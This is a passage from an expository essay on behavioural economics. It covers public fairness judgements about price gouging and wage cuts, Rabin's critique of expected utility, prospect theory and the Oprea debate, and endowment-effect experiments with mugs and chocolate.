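These surveys show what the public thinks of firms, and a firm may respect the public's rules for selfish reasons. Suppose the owner of the hardware store has 40 shovels and can sell them all at either price. Raising the price from $15 to $20 would earn him an extra $200. If each regular customer brings him $25 a year in profit, losing nine of them for a year would cost him more than that. A selfish owner who expects to lose that many will keep the price at $15, just as he would if he cared about his customers.

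Kahneman and his colleagues described two ways to revise economic theory. In the conservative version, firms still maximise profit, but they deal with people who will pay to avoid or punish unfairness, as the Cornell students did. In the radical version, some firms want to be fair. The public seems to believe something like the radical version. People guessed that diners would leave the same tip, about $1.27 on a $10 meal, whether they visited the restaurant often or would never return. They also expected a mechanic to be about as honest with a tourist as with a regular customer.

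The researchers' main example of an actual firm is less clear. During a petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its customers and kept its price the same, although there were no price controls or threat of them. Confidential company documents show that its officers worried about their public image and wanted to appear fair. Both a decent company and one that wanted to keep its customers could be expected to act this way.

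The conservative version still requires customers to act on their disapproval, but respondents on the telephone only had to call a price unfair. Similarly, 68 per cent said they would go to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed, but they did not have to make the trip.

In *Estimating the distaste for price gouging with incentivized consumer reports*, Holz, Jimenez Duran and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024) gave people the chance to report sellers who had raised the price of personal protective equipment. More than 75 per cent gave up money to do so, even if other people were willing to buy at those prices. Since 34 American states prohibit price increases in emergencies, some participants may have wanted to enforce the law, but the reports also reflected a dislike of the sellers' profits.

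Customers can also make an unpopular price unprofitable. *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) reports an experiment with a mail-order firm that charged more for larger sizes of women's clothing. Customers who needed those sizes seemed to find the higher price unfair, and charging it reduced gross profits by 6 to 8 per cent. *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) describes a second experiment, which followed more than 50,000 customers over 28 months. Customers who saw a retailer charging less for something they had already bought from it made fewer purchases afterwards, and the best customers reacted most strongly. Firms may therefore have reason to avoid both raising and cutting prices.

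### Prices in emergencies

If firms respect the rule about shortages, prices should stay where they were after a disaster and shops should run out of goods. Dinerstein, Lucas and colleagues found roughly this pattern in American shops during storms and other disasters (*The Effects and Effectiveness of Emergency Price Controls During Natural Disasters*, 2025). Sales of durable supplies such as batteries, bottled water and flashlights rose by 24 to 88 per cent, and shops were more likely to sell out of staples such as bread, milk and eggs. Yet for most products the researchers could rule out an average price increase of more than 1 per cent.

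A minority of retailers did raise prices sharply. During a disaster, the chance that a shop raised its price for flashlights by at least half went up by 3.5 percentage points. Fear of the law does not seem to explain why the others held back, because price changes were similar in states with and without laws against price gouging.

However, prices can stay steady for reasons other than fairness. In 2003 a strike and lockout at supermarkets in Southern California sent shoppers to other stores, whose sales rose by a third. Gagnon and López-Salido (2014), in *Small Price Responses to Large Demand Shocks*, found that prices at those stores rose by only about 2 per cent, and by about the same amount at the stores that had lost customers. They argue that competition keeps a supermarket from charging much more, because it can restock at much the same cost however much it sells. They suggest that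 after a snowstorm there may also be too little time to change prices. Chains also set most prices centrally, so a local supermarket manager may be unable to change the price of a shovel after a storm.

This explains steady prices better when shelves are full than when they are empty. Cavallo, Cavallo and Rigobon report in *Prices and Supply Disruptions During Natural Disasters* that the number of goods on sale in supermarkets fell by 32 per cent after the 2010 earthquake in Chile and by 17 per cent after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, yet prices stayed fairly stable for months. Shops that could not restock could presumably have charged more for what they had left, so their restraint fits the fairness rules well, whether they were being considerate or protecting their reputations.

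### Wages in a recession

Economists have long wondered why employers rarely cut wages when many people are looking for work. One explanation is that firms offer long-term employees a steady wage as a kind of insurance. But few people stay long as car washers or stock clerks, and Okun noticed that employers seldom cut their pay in a recession either, even when it was well above the legal minimum. Fairness can explain this, since even a car washer has a usual wage. The evidence on wages is thinner than on prices, though. Okun called his observation "casual empiricism", and Kahneman and colleagues asked people for their opinions about wage cuts but didn't study any real ones.

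Their theory implies that pay should depend more on how well the firm is doing than on local unemployment, which is a more specific prediction than that wages never fall. In one pair of questions, a company in an area of severe unemployment cut wages by 5 per cent. If the company had been making money, 77 per cent of people thought the cut unfair, but only 32 per cent did if it had been losing money.

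People also judge pay changes differently when prices are rising. When a company cut pay by 7 per cent with no inflation, 62 per cent called it unfair. When it raised pay by 5 per cent with inflation at 12 per cent, only 22 per cent called it unfair, although workers could buy about 6 per cent less than before, nearly as large a loss as the cut. This is another framing effect, and it suggests that employers can reduce real wages more easily during inflation. They can also cut bonuses, since only 20 per cent objected when a firm cancelled a 10 per cent annual bonus, while 61 per cent objected to a 10 per cent wage cut.

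### Asking again

Bruno Frey, whose report had introduced Kahneman to economic man, was one of the first people to repeat the shovel question. In 1987 he and Werner Pommerehne found that 83 per cent of respondents in Switzerland and West Germany thought the price increase unfair. In 1990 the economist Robert Shiller and his colleagues asked whether florists could fairly raise prices on a holiday when flowers were in demand. In New York 68 per cent of respondents said it was unfair, as did 66 per cent in Moscow, after seven decades of communism.

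Americans seemed much more tolerant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2021) asked 65 people online the original shovel question, and fewer than half thought the increase unfair. People may have grown used to airlines and taxi apps that charge more at busy times. But these participants also judged an increase to $50, with the two questions in random order, and the researchers found that a moderate increase seems more acceptable to people who have just considered a huge one. The Canadians had no such comparison, so the two figures do not show how far opinion has changed.

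Snir, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Price Gouging or Market Forces?*, avoided this problem in surveys of 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis in late 2020. They described price increases of about 30 per cent and showed each person only one version for each product. When the cause was higher demand, 56 per cent of the Americans and 82 per cent of the Israelis found the increases unacceptable. When the cause was a supply shortage during lockdowns, the figures were 46 and 68 per cent.

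Dual entitlement predicts the direction of these differences, but they are much smaller than the gap between the shovels and the lettuce in Canada. Even when a supply shortage caused the increase, 68 per cent of the Americans objected to a higher price for toilet paper. The wording may be partly responsible, because a supply shortage does not necessarily mean that the shop paid more. When the researchers gave no reason for an increase, people judged it about as harshly as one caused by demand, so a shop whose costs have risen would do well to tell its customers.

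Judgements of fairness also depend on what a firm does with the money. In the Canadian surveys, 74 per cent of people objected when a store auctioned its last Cabbage Patch doll, a sought-after toy, just before Christmas, but only 21 per cent did if the proceeds went to UNICEF. Buccafusco and colleagues found something similar when a supermarket raised the price of hand sanitiser from $3 to $4. About 43 per cent of people thought this unfair when told nothing more, but fewer than a fifth did when a sign promised that the extra profit would pay for leave for workers affected by Covid-19.

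## Tastes and current position: the refused small bet

Kahneman was puzzled that an economist's indifference map never shows the person's current position. The standard theory of risk also leaves this out. It assigns one utility to having $3 million and another to having $1.1 million, regardless of whether the owner was richer or poorer last month.

Kahneman illustrated the problem with two investors, here called Ann and Beth, who open their monthly reports from a broker. Ann learns that her wealth has fallen from 4 million to 3 million, and Beth that hers has risen from 1 million to 1.1 million. Ann has more reason to be satisfied with her finances, but Beth is probably happier today.

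In the standard theory, only total wealth matters. Kahneman thought this fitted a mature and reasonable attitude to money, which may be why economists kept the theory for so long, but he did not think it described real people. An economist could answer that Ann's disappointment will pass and that she will ignore it in her next decision. A good way to test this is to offer people a bet so small that winning or losing would hardly change their wealth.

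### The utility of wealth

Daniel Bernoulli introduced the utility of wealth in 1738 to solve a puzzle about a game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player receives 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds half a ducat to the average winnings. There is no limit to the number of possible prizes, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play.

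Bernoulli answered that an extra ducat matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. He assumed it is worth half as much to someone who already has twice as much money. A man with no other money would then value the game at only 2 ducats.

The same assumption explains why people are cautious. When someone bets at even odds, the dollars he could lose are worth slightly more to him than the dollars he could win. In Bernoulli's theory, this is the only reason to refuse a bet that makes money on average. It is a very weak reason to refuse a small bet, because gaining or losing a hundred dollars hardly changes what a dollar is worth. Someone whose utility is the square root of his wealth would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only if he had less than about $1,050. According to Kahneman, most people refuse this bet, and few of them can be that poor.

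### Rabin's argument

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin worked out what a person's utility of wealth would have to look like for her to refuse such a bet. Suppose that she refuses it however much she has, and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. Refusing the bet at wealth w means that

u(w + 105) − u(w) < u(w) − u(w − 100)

In words, the $105 she could win would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. Let m(x) be the value to her of one more dollar when her wealth is x. Each dollar she could win is worth at least m(w + 105), and each dollar she could lose is worth at most m(w − 100). It follows that

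105 × m(w + 105) < 100 × m(w − 100)

An extra dollar must therefore lose at least 4.8 per cent of its value to her each time her wealth grows by $205, and these losses compound quickly.

| Increase in wealth | Most that an extra dollar can be worth to her, compared with one now |
|---|---|
| $205 | 95 cents |
| $2,050 | 61 cents |
| $9,840 | 10 cents |
| $20,500 | less than 1 cent |

Hardly anyone who became $10,000 richer would feel that a dollar had lost nine-tenths of its value. The consequences for larger bets are even stranger. Measured in dollars at their present value to her, the first $205 of a prize is worth at most $205, and each further $205 is worth at most 95.2 per cent of the $205 before it. The total never exceeds $4,305, however large the prize. Dollars also become at least 5 per cent more valuable with each $205 she loses, so losing $3,075 would cost her the equivalent of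 at least $4,424. She must therefore refuse to risk $3,075 on a coin toss even if she could win a billion dollars.

The premise is open to doubt because nobody can observe one person at every level of wealth. Rabin and Thaler gave a version that assumes less: she would refuse the small bet whenever she had less than $350,000, and above that level an extra dollar does not become more valuable to her as she gets richer. Using a tighter calculation than the one above, they showed that with $340,000 she would turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Kahneman thought most people would find this refusal absurd.

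It is hard to see why someone who refuses the small bet today would accept it after becoming slightly richer. But a defender who says that people refuse it only at their current wealth has to assume that she would. Refusing the bet over a wealth range of only $10,000 is enough to reduce the value of a dollar at the top of the range to a tenth of its value at the bottom.

Rabin's proof relies on the expected utility formula, but *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to theories that combine utilities and probabilities in other ways. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from attaching utility to total wealth.

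### Prospect theory

Kahneman had come to suspect the same thing in a different way. When he began to study decision theory, he asked Tversky why the theory defined utility by levels of wealth. Tversky remembered that the economist Harry Markowitz had used changes in wealth instead, and the two soon decided to do the same.

According to Starmer and Sugden, Markowitz noticed in 1952 that many people pay to insure themselves against large losses and also pay to gamble for small stakes, although both cost them money on average. He also noticed that gamblers take more risks after winning a little than after losing a little. He could explain both facts by measuring gains and losses from a person's customary wealth.

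Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. In place of the utility of wealth, it has a value function, which gives a number to each gain or loss from the reference point. Further gains add less and less value, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 matters more than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. Further losses hurt less and less in the same way, which makes people willing to gamble when they are trying to avoid a loss. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, with a sharp bend at the reference point, and this represents loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to their participants' choices:

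value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

For a rough calculation it is enough to count gains at face value and losses double. The small bet is then worth

0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −47.5

and the large one is worth

0.5 × 635,670 − 0.5 × 2 × 4,000 = 313,835

so she refuses the small bet and accepts the large one. The 1992 formula leads to the same two choices.

Under prospect theory, she refuses the bet for the same reason whether she has $10,000 or $340,000, because it offers her the same gain and the same loss. Her refusals therefore aren't evidence of how the value of a dollar changes with wealth, and they don't compound into Rabin's absurd conclusion.

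The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. People give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. In the 1992 estimates for gains, a 10 per cent chance counted as about 19 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 71 per cent. These two weights add up to only 90 per cent, while a certainty counts in full, which helps explain why certainty attracts people in Allais's problem.

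Together, the weights and the value function predict what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely but gamble when it is unlikely, as when they buy lottery tickets. They also tend to gamble when a loss is likely but pay to avoid an unlikely one, as when they buy insurance.

### Two versions of the theory

Because the 1979 version of the theory weighted each probability separately, it could rank a worse gamble above a better one. Suppose that a 5 per cent chance counts as 13 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 19 per cent, and for simplicity that each dollar has the same value. Ticket X gives a 10 per cent chance of $101. Ticket Y gives a 5 per cent chance of $101 and a separate 5 per cent chance of $100, so X is at least as good whatever happens. But under the theory, X is worth 0.19 × 101, or about $19, and Y is worth 0.13 × 101 +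 0.13 × 100, or about $26.

Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by adding a stage they called editing, in which people simplify the options before weighing them, for instance by rounding the numbers, and reject any option they can see is worse than another. Someone who compares X and Y directly will therefore choose X. Yet she would also choose Y over a sure $22, and a sure $22 over X, so her preferences are circular.

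The 1992 version removes the problem by taking account of how outcomes rank. It gives the whole 10 per cent chance of winning at least $100 a weight of 19 per cent and divides this weight between the two prizes, so Y is never worth more than X. The mathematics came from economists, especially John Quiggin. The new version did not include an account of editing.

In 1999 Starmer reported an experiment in which people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, as the older version of prospect theory predicted. He and Sugden teased Kahneman that making the theory more rational had made it less accurate. Kahneman seemed pleased. "That was Amos," he said of the change, adding that Tversky had been too eager to appeal to economists. The story comes from Starmer and Sugden, who had a stake in it, but it fits Kahneman's other remarks. He cared more about describing how people think than about having a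 consistent formula.

### Utility of income, or of feelings

Some economists thought Rabin's argument against expected utility theory was too broad. James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that the problem affects only the expected utility of wealth. According to Schechter's (2006) summary of their reply in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, it does not affect the expected utility of income.

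This is correct as a point of logic. The rules of expected utility theory govern how preferences among gambles must fit together, but don't specify what the prizes are. An agent can obey the rules while attaching utility to the $105 she might gain and the $100 she might lose. Her refusals at different levels of wealth then all reflect how she values those two amounts, just as in prospect theory, and she can accept the large bet without breaking the rules.

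But economists who reply this way give up the assumption that Kahneman was attacking. If utility depends on the income from a bet, then present wealth is the reference point, and preferences between final states depend on what a person has now. These economists also lose the best argument for the old theory, that a sensible person should consider what she will end up with. People who imagined being $300 or $500 richer faced the same final amounts, but most played safe in the first case and gambled in the second. An economist who defines utility on income can account for this pattern of choices but can hardly recommend it.

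He also has to decide what counts as one piece of income. An investor might count gains and losses for each purchase, each month or each decade, and the rules of expected utility do not determine which. In 1995 Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler proposed that investors avoid shares because they are loss-averse and short-sighted, evaluating their shares too often. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two studies that separately varied how often people saw their results and how often they could change their investments. The frequency of decisions, not of feedback, explained their caution. A person's attitude to the same investment can therefore depend on how often she is asked to decide about it.

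Another defence counts feelings as part of the outcome. Losing the bet means having $100 less and also feeling foolish, and a sensible person may want to avoid both. This defence is quite persuasive for Rabin's small bet. The bet is worth only $2.50 on average, so refusing it is reasonable for anyone who would pay another $5 to avoid feeling foolish after a loss. The same feeling would hardly matter beside a prize of $635,670.

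Defending the refusal this way also means accepting Kahneman's point about Ann and Beth, because the feeling comes from losing money, not from having too little of it. The feeling is only another of Kahneman's epicycles unless it leads to predictions of its own.

### How much more losses weigh

Kahneman wrote in 2003 that estimates of loss aversion converged on a value of about 2. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a similar average of 1.96, with a likely range from 1.82 to 2.10. The replication by Ruggeri and colleagues also suggests that the choices behind prospect theory were not specific to the time and place of the original studies.

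An average of about 2 does not mean that everyone counts losses double, or that the same person does so in every situation. It also doesn't explain why people refuse bets. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that the evidence does not support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains. They pointed out that many of the findings psychologists and economists attribute to loss aversion could have other causes, such as inertia.

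Someone who refuses a small bet avoids a possible loss but also keeps things as they are, so the refusal could come from an aversion to losses or from a dislike of change. An experimenter cannot separate these explanations by collecting more refusals. She needs a choice in which keeping things as they are is not an option, or in which accepting the bet takes no more initiative than refusing it.

Evidence from markets has a similar weakness. Kahneman mentioned property markets where few properties sell after prices fall, apparently because owners will not accept less than an earlier price. Loss aversion explains this well, since the earlier price should be irrelevant to a seller who thinks only about her final wealth. But some owners may refuse to sell because they believe that prices will recover.

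### The same pattern without risk

The economist Ryan Oprea raised a more basic doubt, that people may undervalue or overvalue gambles because working out what they are worth takes effort, rather than because they have any special attitude to risk or loss. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* by creating prizes that look like lotteries but involve no risk.

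Oprea described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty. The computer opens one box at random and pays out what is inside, which gives the participant a 90 per cent chance of $25. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer opens all the boxes and pays the total divided by 100, so the participant receives $22.50. Anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake rather than showing a dislike of risk, because the payment is certain.

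In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. They chose between a set of boxes and each of a list of rising sums of money, and Oprea took the point where they switched as their valuation. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, as prospect theory predicts, and did the reverse with losses. But they made the same errors with the mirrors, where the fourfold pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong as with the lotteries.

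Oprea tested loss aversion with boxes that mixed gains and losses. Suppose 50 boxes each take away $10 and the other 50 contain $14. A loss-averse person may well refuse this as a lottery. The mirror pays $2 for certain, so refusing it means turning down free money. Participants demanded too much before accepting such mirrors, and this apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong as with the lotteries. The mirror of Rabin's small bet would pay a certain $2.50. If people would refuse that too, their refusal of the bet is little evidence of how they feel about losing.

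People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average value of the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14 per cent of participants showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors, as they should if it came purely from their attitude to risk. Making the arithmetic easier, by using 4 boxes instead of 100, changed little. The results were less striking when Oprea tested 113 students with stakes five times as high. The fourfold pattern was then 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong.

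### Confused participants

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and concluded that many participants had not understood the task. They found that 75 per cent had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions about the instructions. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

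Uri Simonsohn, one of the four, explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10 per cent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, which is near the bottom of the scale, so someone who answers at random will usually name a higher figure. A 90 per cent chance is worth $22.50, so a random answer will usually be lower. Careless people will therefore seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, in both mirrors and lotteries. Oprea's participants did show signs of carelessness, as 21 per cent of them valued a prospect more highly than one that was plainly better, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier research.

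Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his critics had reached their result by using medians. Among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts. He had also written the questions to teach the rules, and participants made fewer mistakes as they went along, so a single early mistake does not show that someone was still confused later.

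Both sides describe the same data accurately. Most of the careful participants' valuations were right or nearly right, and a minority were wrong by enough to move the average. Oprea points out that about three-quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts, but this also follows from Simonsohn's argument about the scale, so it does not show which side is right. George Wu, another critic, has since asked people to choose between two options instead of naming values. Random answers cannot create the pattern in such choices, and Wu found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently. On present evidence, difficulty probably explains some of what experimenters have measured as loss aversion and probability weighting, but less than Oprea's main experiment suggested.

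The decision theorist Peter Wakker argues in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025) that Oprea's results, even if they are right, support prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had based the value function on general principles of perception, such as the way people notice changes in brightness or temperature, and had cited evidence from choices without risk. They also did not think the resulting choices were rational, and wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that his article rejects prospect theory, and says that researchers have long been unsure exactly what the theory describes.

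Either explanation for refusing the small bet conflicts with the Homo economicus model. If people refuse it because losses matter more to them than gains, their preferences depend on their current position. If they refuse it because they cannot easily tell what it is worth, they are not maximising anything very exactly. The difference matters more to someone who gives advice, such as a financial adviser, who should probably respect a client's real dislike of losses but ought to explain the calculation if the client has merely misjudged what an investment is worth.

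### One deviation at a time

Prospect theory persuaded many economists to take psychology seriously, but Kahneman had mixed feelings about how it did so. In the interview with Herfeld, he said that he and Tversky had "played by the rules" of decision theory. In his view, the theory was acceptable because it was a fairly good formal theory of a very limited subject. It was important for other reasons, mainly the ideas of the reference point and loss aversion.

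Kahneman thought behavioural economists had kept too much of the old framework. In 2003 he complained that the agents in their models were still "fully rational, except for" one departure that explained a particular set of findings. In one model of the stock market, all the traders believe they are above average, and in another they jump to conclusions. An economist who moves on to a new anomaly often leaves out the earlier departures. Fehr and Schmidt's agents, for example, dislike inequality but handle probabilities correctly. Kahneman feared that research of this kind might never accumulate into a common theory of behaviour.

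Starmer and Sugden agree that much of behavioural economics works this way, but they think Kahneman misjudged the method. They distinguish two uses of a model. Economists who want to predict something need the best model available, and may have to leave out causes they know to be real. To find out whether a particular cause exists, they need a model that adds only that cause and holds everything else constant, but they need not believe that people are otherwise rational. Knowledge can accumulate in the second case as a list of causes, even if nobody combines them into one theory.

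Starmer and Sugden's best example comes from their own research. With the economist Graham Loomes, Sugden developed a theory that added one reasonable motive, regret, to the standard theory. In it, people care how their result compares with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. The theory predicted that people would sometimes choose in circles, and experiments found that they did. But further tests showed that much of this had little to do with regret. People give an event more weight when someone splits it into parts, as when a 10 per cent chance becomes two chances of 5 per cent. Starmer and Sugden call this event splitting. They were not looking for this mistake of intuition, but work on the regret theory led them to it. It also explains much of the circular choice that had pleased Kahneman in 1999.

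Kahneman had not thought of such work as behavioural. When Starmer and Sugden asked him about it in 2004, he said that research like theirs rested on assumptions about rationality. They reply that his own experiments did too. In the disease problem, he and Tversky took a principle of rational choice, changed one thing that it treats as irrelevant, and looked for a difference in people's choices. He was also content for psychology to have many separate findings and no general theory, so he could hardly object to economics for lacking one.

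This is a good defence of the method for making discoveries. It is less help in predicting a decision that has several causes at once, and Starmer and Sugden concede that the method cannot lead directly to a comprehensive theory. Suppose that a firm in difficulty asks its staff to take a pay cut in return for a share of future profits. Each employee has to consider a certain loss, an uncertain gain and whether the firm is treating her fairly. Economists have models of all three, but adding them together would not tell the firm how many people will accept, because an employee's sense of fairness may change what she regards as a loss.

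## Tastes and ownership: the coffee mug trades

Loss aversion should also affect choices that involve no risk. Someone who owns a thing will see selling it as a loss, and someone who doesn't will see getting it as a gain. The owner should then ask more for it than the other person would pay. Thaler described this pattern in 1980 and named it the endowment effect.

Under standard theory, the two prices should be almost the same. Zeiler (2018), in *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?*, gives the example of a man who is equally happy with one mug and $10 or with two mugs and $5. If he has one mug, he will pay up to $5 for another, and if he has two, he will sell one for anything over $5. Owning a mug makes him slightly richer, which could raise his selling price a little, but a mug is too cheap for this to matter.

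Surveys in the 1970s found much larger differences. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) cites one in which hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to save a duck habitat but would demand $1,044 to accept its destruction. No money changed hands, though, and people used to bargaining may name a high price whenever anyone asks them to sell.

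### Twenty-two mugs

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, replaced the survey questions with real markets. In their first experiment, they gave every other student in a group of 44 at Cornell a university mug that cost $6 in the bookstore. Everyone examined a mug, either their own or a neighbour's. For each price on a list, the owners marked whether they would sell, and the other students marked whether they would buy with their own money. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand and the number of trades. They ran the market four times so the students could learn, then carried out the trades from one round chosen at random, so the students had to take every round seriously.

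Standard theory predicts that about half the mugs should be sold, whatever the students' tastes, provided that owning a mug does not change its value to them. If trading costs nothing, the 22 mugs should end up with the half of the 44 students who value them most. The experimenters handed out the mugs without regard to taste, so about 11 of those 22 students should already have one. The other 11 should buy theirs from the 11 owners who value mugs less.

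| Round | Trades (11 expected) | Market price | Median buyer would pay | Median owner would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $4.25 | $2.75 | $5.25 |
| 2 | 1 | $4.75 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| 3 | 2 | $4.50 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| 4 | 2 | $4.25 | $2.25 | $5.25 |

The students who had been buyers then received boxed pens, and only four or five of these were traded in each round. Across four experiments with mugs, pens and binoculars, people made 31 per cent of the predicted trades. Kahneman later gave the figure as about half, which makes the standard theory's predictions look more accurate than they were.

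Before they saw the mugs, the same students had traded tokens under the same rules. Each student learned privately how much the experimenters would pay him for a token, from 25 cents to $8.75. The theory predicted that half the tokens, 11, would change hands too. In three rounds the students made 12, 11 and 10 trades, at exactly the predicted prices. If students had misunderstood the forms, found trading a nuisance or asked for too much out of habit, they would have traded too few tokens as well.

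The tokens do not rule out every kind of confusion, because a student could read the value of his token on a sheet of paper but had to decide for himself what a mug was worth. Kahneman and colleagues recognised this difference and thought that people feel no loss when they exchange a $5 bill for $6, and that the endowment effect appears only when someone cannot directly compare what he gives up with what he gets.

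Some economists suspected that students were misstating their values to influence the market price. To prevent this, the researchers ran another experiment with 59 students and drew the price at random. The median owner still wanted $5.75 and the median buyer would pay only $2.25.

Kahneman and colleagues also reported no sign that buying and selling prices converged with practice. This holds for the market in the table, but less well for one with about 74 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Over five rounds there, the median owner's price fell from 3.8 times the median buyer's to 1.8 times, although the number of trades rose only from six to eight, compared with about 18 expected.

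### Sellers, buyers and choosers

A gap between buyers' and sellers' prices could mean that sellers are reluctant to give up mugs or that buyers are reluctant to spend money. To find out which, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of choosers, who did not own a mug and chose at each price between receiving a mug and receiving the money.

| Participants | Sellers' median | Choosers' median | Buyers' median | Trades (expected) |
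|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 (12.5) |
| 117 students | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 (19) |

A seller and a chooser are equally rich and have the same options, since each will go home with either a mug or a sum of money. If preferences were reference-independent, they would value the mug equally, but sellers valued it at least twice as highly. Loss aversion roughly predicts this. If a mug is worth $3.50 as a gain and losses count double, an owner will want $7 for it.

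The researchers concluded that people were reluctant to sell but not very reluctant to buy. The first group supports this better than the second, in which buyers offered $1.50 less than choosers. But if buyers had fully counted the money as a loss, they would have offered only about half as much as choosers, and the buyers in both groups offered more than that.

### Mugs for chocolate

Knetsch had already shown that the effect does not depend on money. He gave each of 76 students at the University of Victoria a mug and asked them to fill in a short questionnaire. He then showed them a large bar of Swiss chocolate and told them to hold up a piece of coloured paper if they wanted to swap. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 chose between the two.

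When students had a free choice, 56 per cent took the mug. If owning something made no difference, about 44 per cent of the mug owners and 56 per cent of the chocolate owners should have traded. Only 11 per cent of the mug owners and 10 per cent of the chocolate owners did. Assuming the classes had similar tastes, at least 79 per cent of students would have kept whichever item Knetsch gave them.

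This directly violates reference-independence. An economist drawing these students' indifference maps would need one map for people who start with a mug and another for people who start with chocolate. Sentimental attachment is an unlikely explanation, because the students had owned the items for only a few minutes. Kahneman and colleagues called this result an "instant endowment effect".

### The Coase theorem

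The result also matters for the Coase theorem, an idea in law and economics named after the economist Ronald Coase. According to the theorem, if people can bargain without cost, who owns a good first does not affect who ends up with it, apart from any effect of the first owner being richer for having it. Whoever values the good most will either keep it or buy it. But this assumes that the same person values it most no matter who owns it first.

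The hunters' answers show what can happen otherwise. Suppose that draining the duck habitat would be worth $600 per hunter to a farmer. If the hunters have a right to the habitat, they will refuse his $600, because they want $1,044 each. If the farmer has the right to drain it, they will offer him only $247 each, and he will drain it. A court that decided who had the right would therefore also decide whether the habitat was drained.

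Kahneman and colleagues tested the theorem with 35 pairs of students, who played a simple game for a chocolate bar. The loser then received a ticket that he could cash for $3 or sell to the winner, who could cash it for $5. Twenty-nine pairs agreed on a sale. The pairs then bargained over the chocolate. The loser would be expected to like chocolate more than the winner did in about half the pairs, so 17 or 18 bars should have changed hands. Only seven did, even though the losers had just made an average of $3.90 from the tickets.

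Some winners may have kept their chocolate as a trophy, but that cannot explain the results of Knetsch's experiment, in which everyone in a class received the same thing. Kahneman and colleagues expected similar behaviour outside the laboratory. For example, they predicted that many winners of Wimbledon's ticket lottery would turn down offers far above what they would have paid for a seat.

If owning a chocolate bar makes a person value it more, fewer trades will benefit both sides. Kahneman and colleagues therefore did not claim that the students were missing such trades. Their interpretation is open to dispute. *Experimenting with the Coase theorem* sets out four explanations of the 1990 results and concludes that only the one they preferred conflicts with the theorem. The conflict depends on whether the owners really wanted their mugs and chocolate more than other people did, or had only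 made a mistake about price.

### Training the participants

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that the students had made a mistake. Experimenters often ask people to name a price and then draw the actual price at random. A buyer gets the good if he named at least the drawn price, and he pays the drawn price. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to him. If he names $4 and the drawn price is $4.50, he misses a bargain. If he names $6 and the drawn price is $5.50, he pays too much. He should therefore name $5, but this isn't obvious to someone who is used to offering less than he would pay.

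Earlier researchers had taken various precautions against such misunderstandings. Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), combined them all. They kept participants' decisions anonymous, trained them thoroughly in the procedure and gave them paid practice. Among these participants, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs disappeared. This was a serious problem for Kahneman and colleagues, who had described loss aversion as one of the "fundamental characteristics of preferences", because training in how to name a price should not change how much someone minds losing a mug.

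The participants had practised by buying and selling lotteries. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data showed a persistent gap for these lotteries. They repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs but a clear gap for lotteries.

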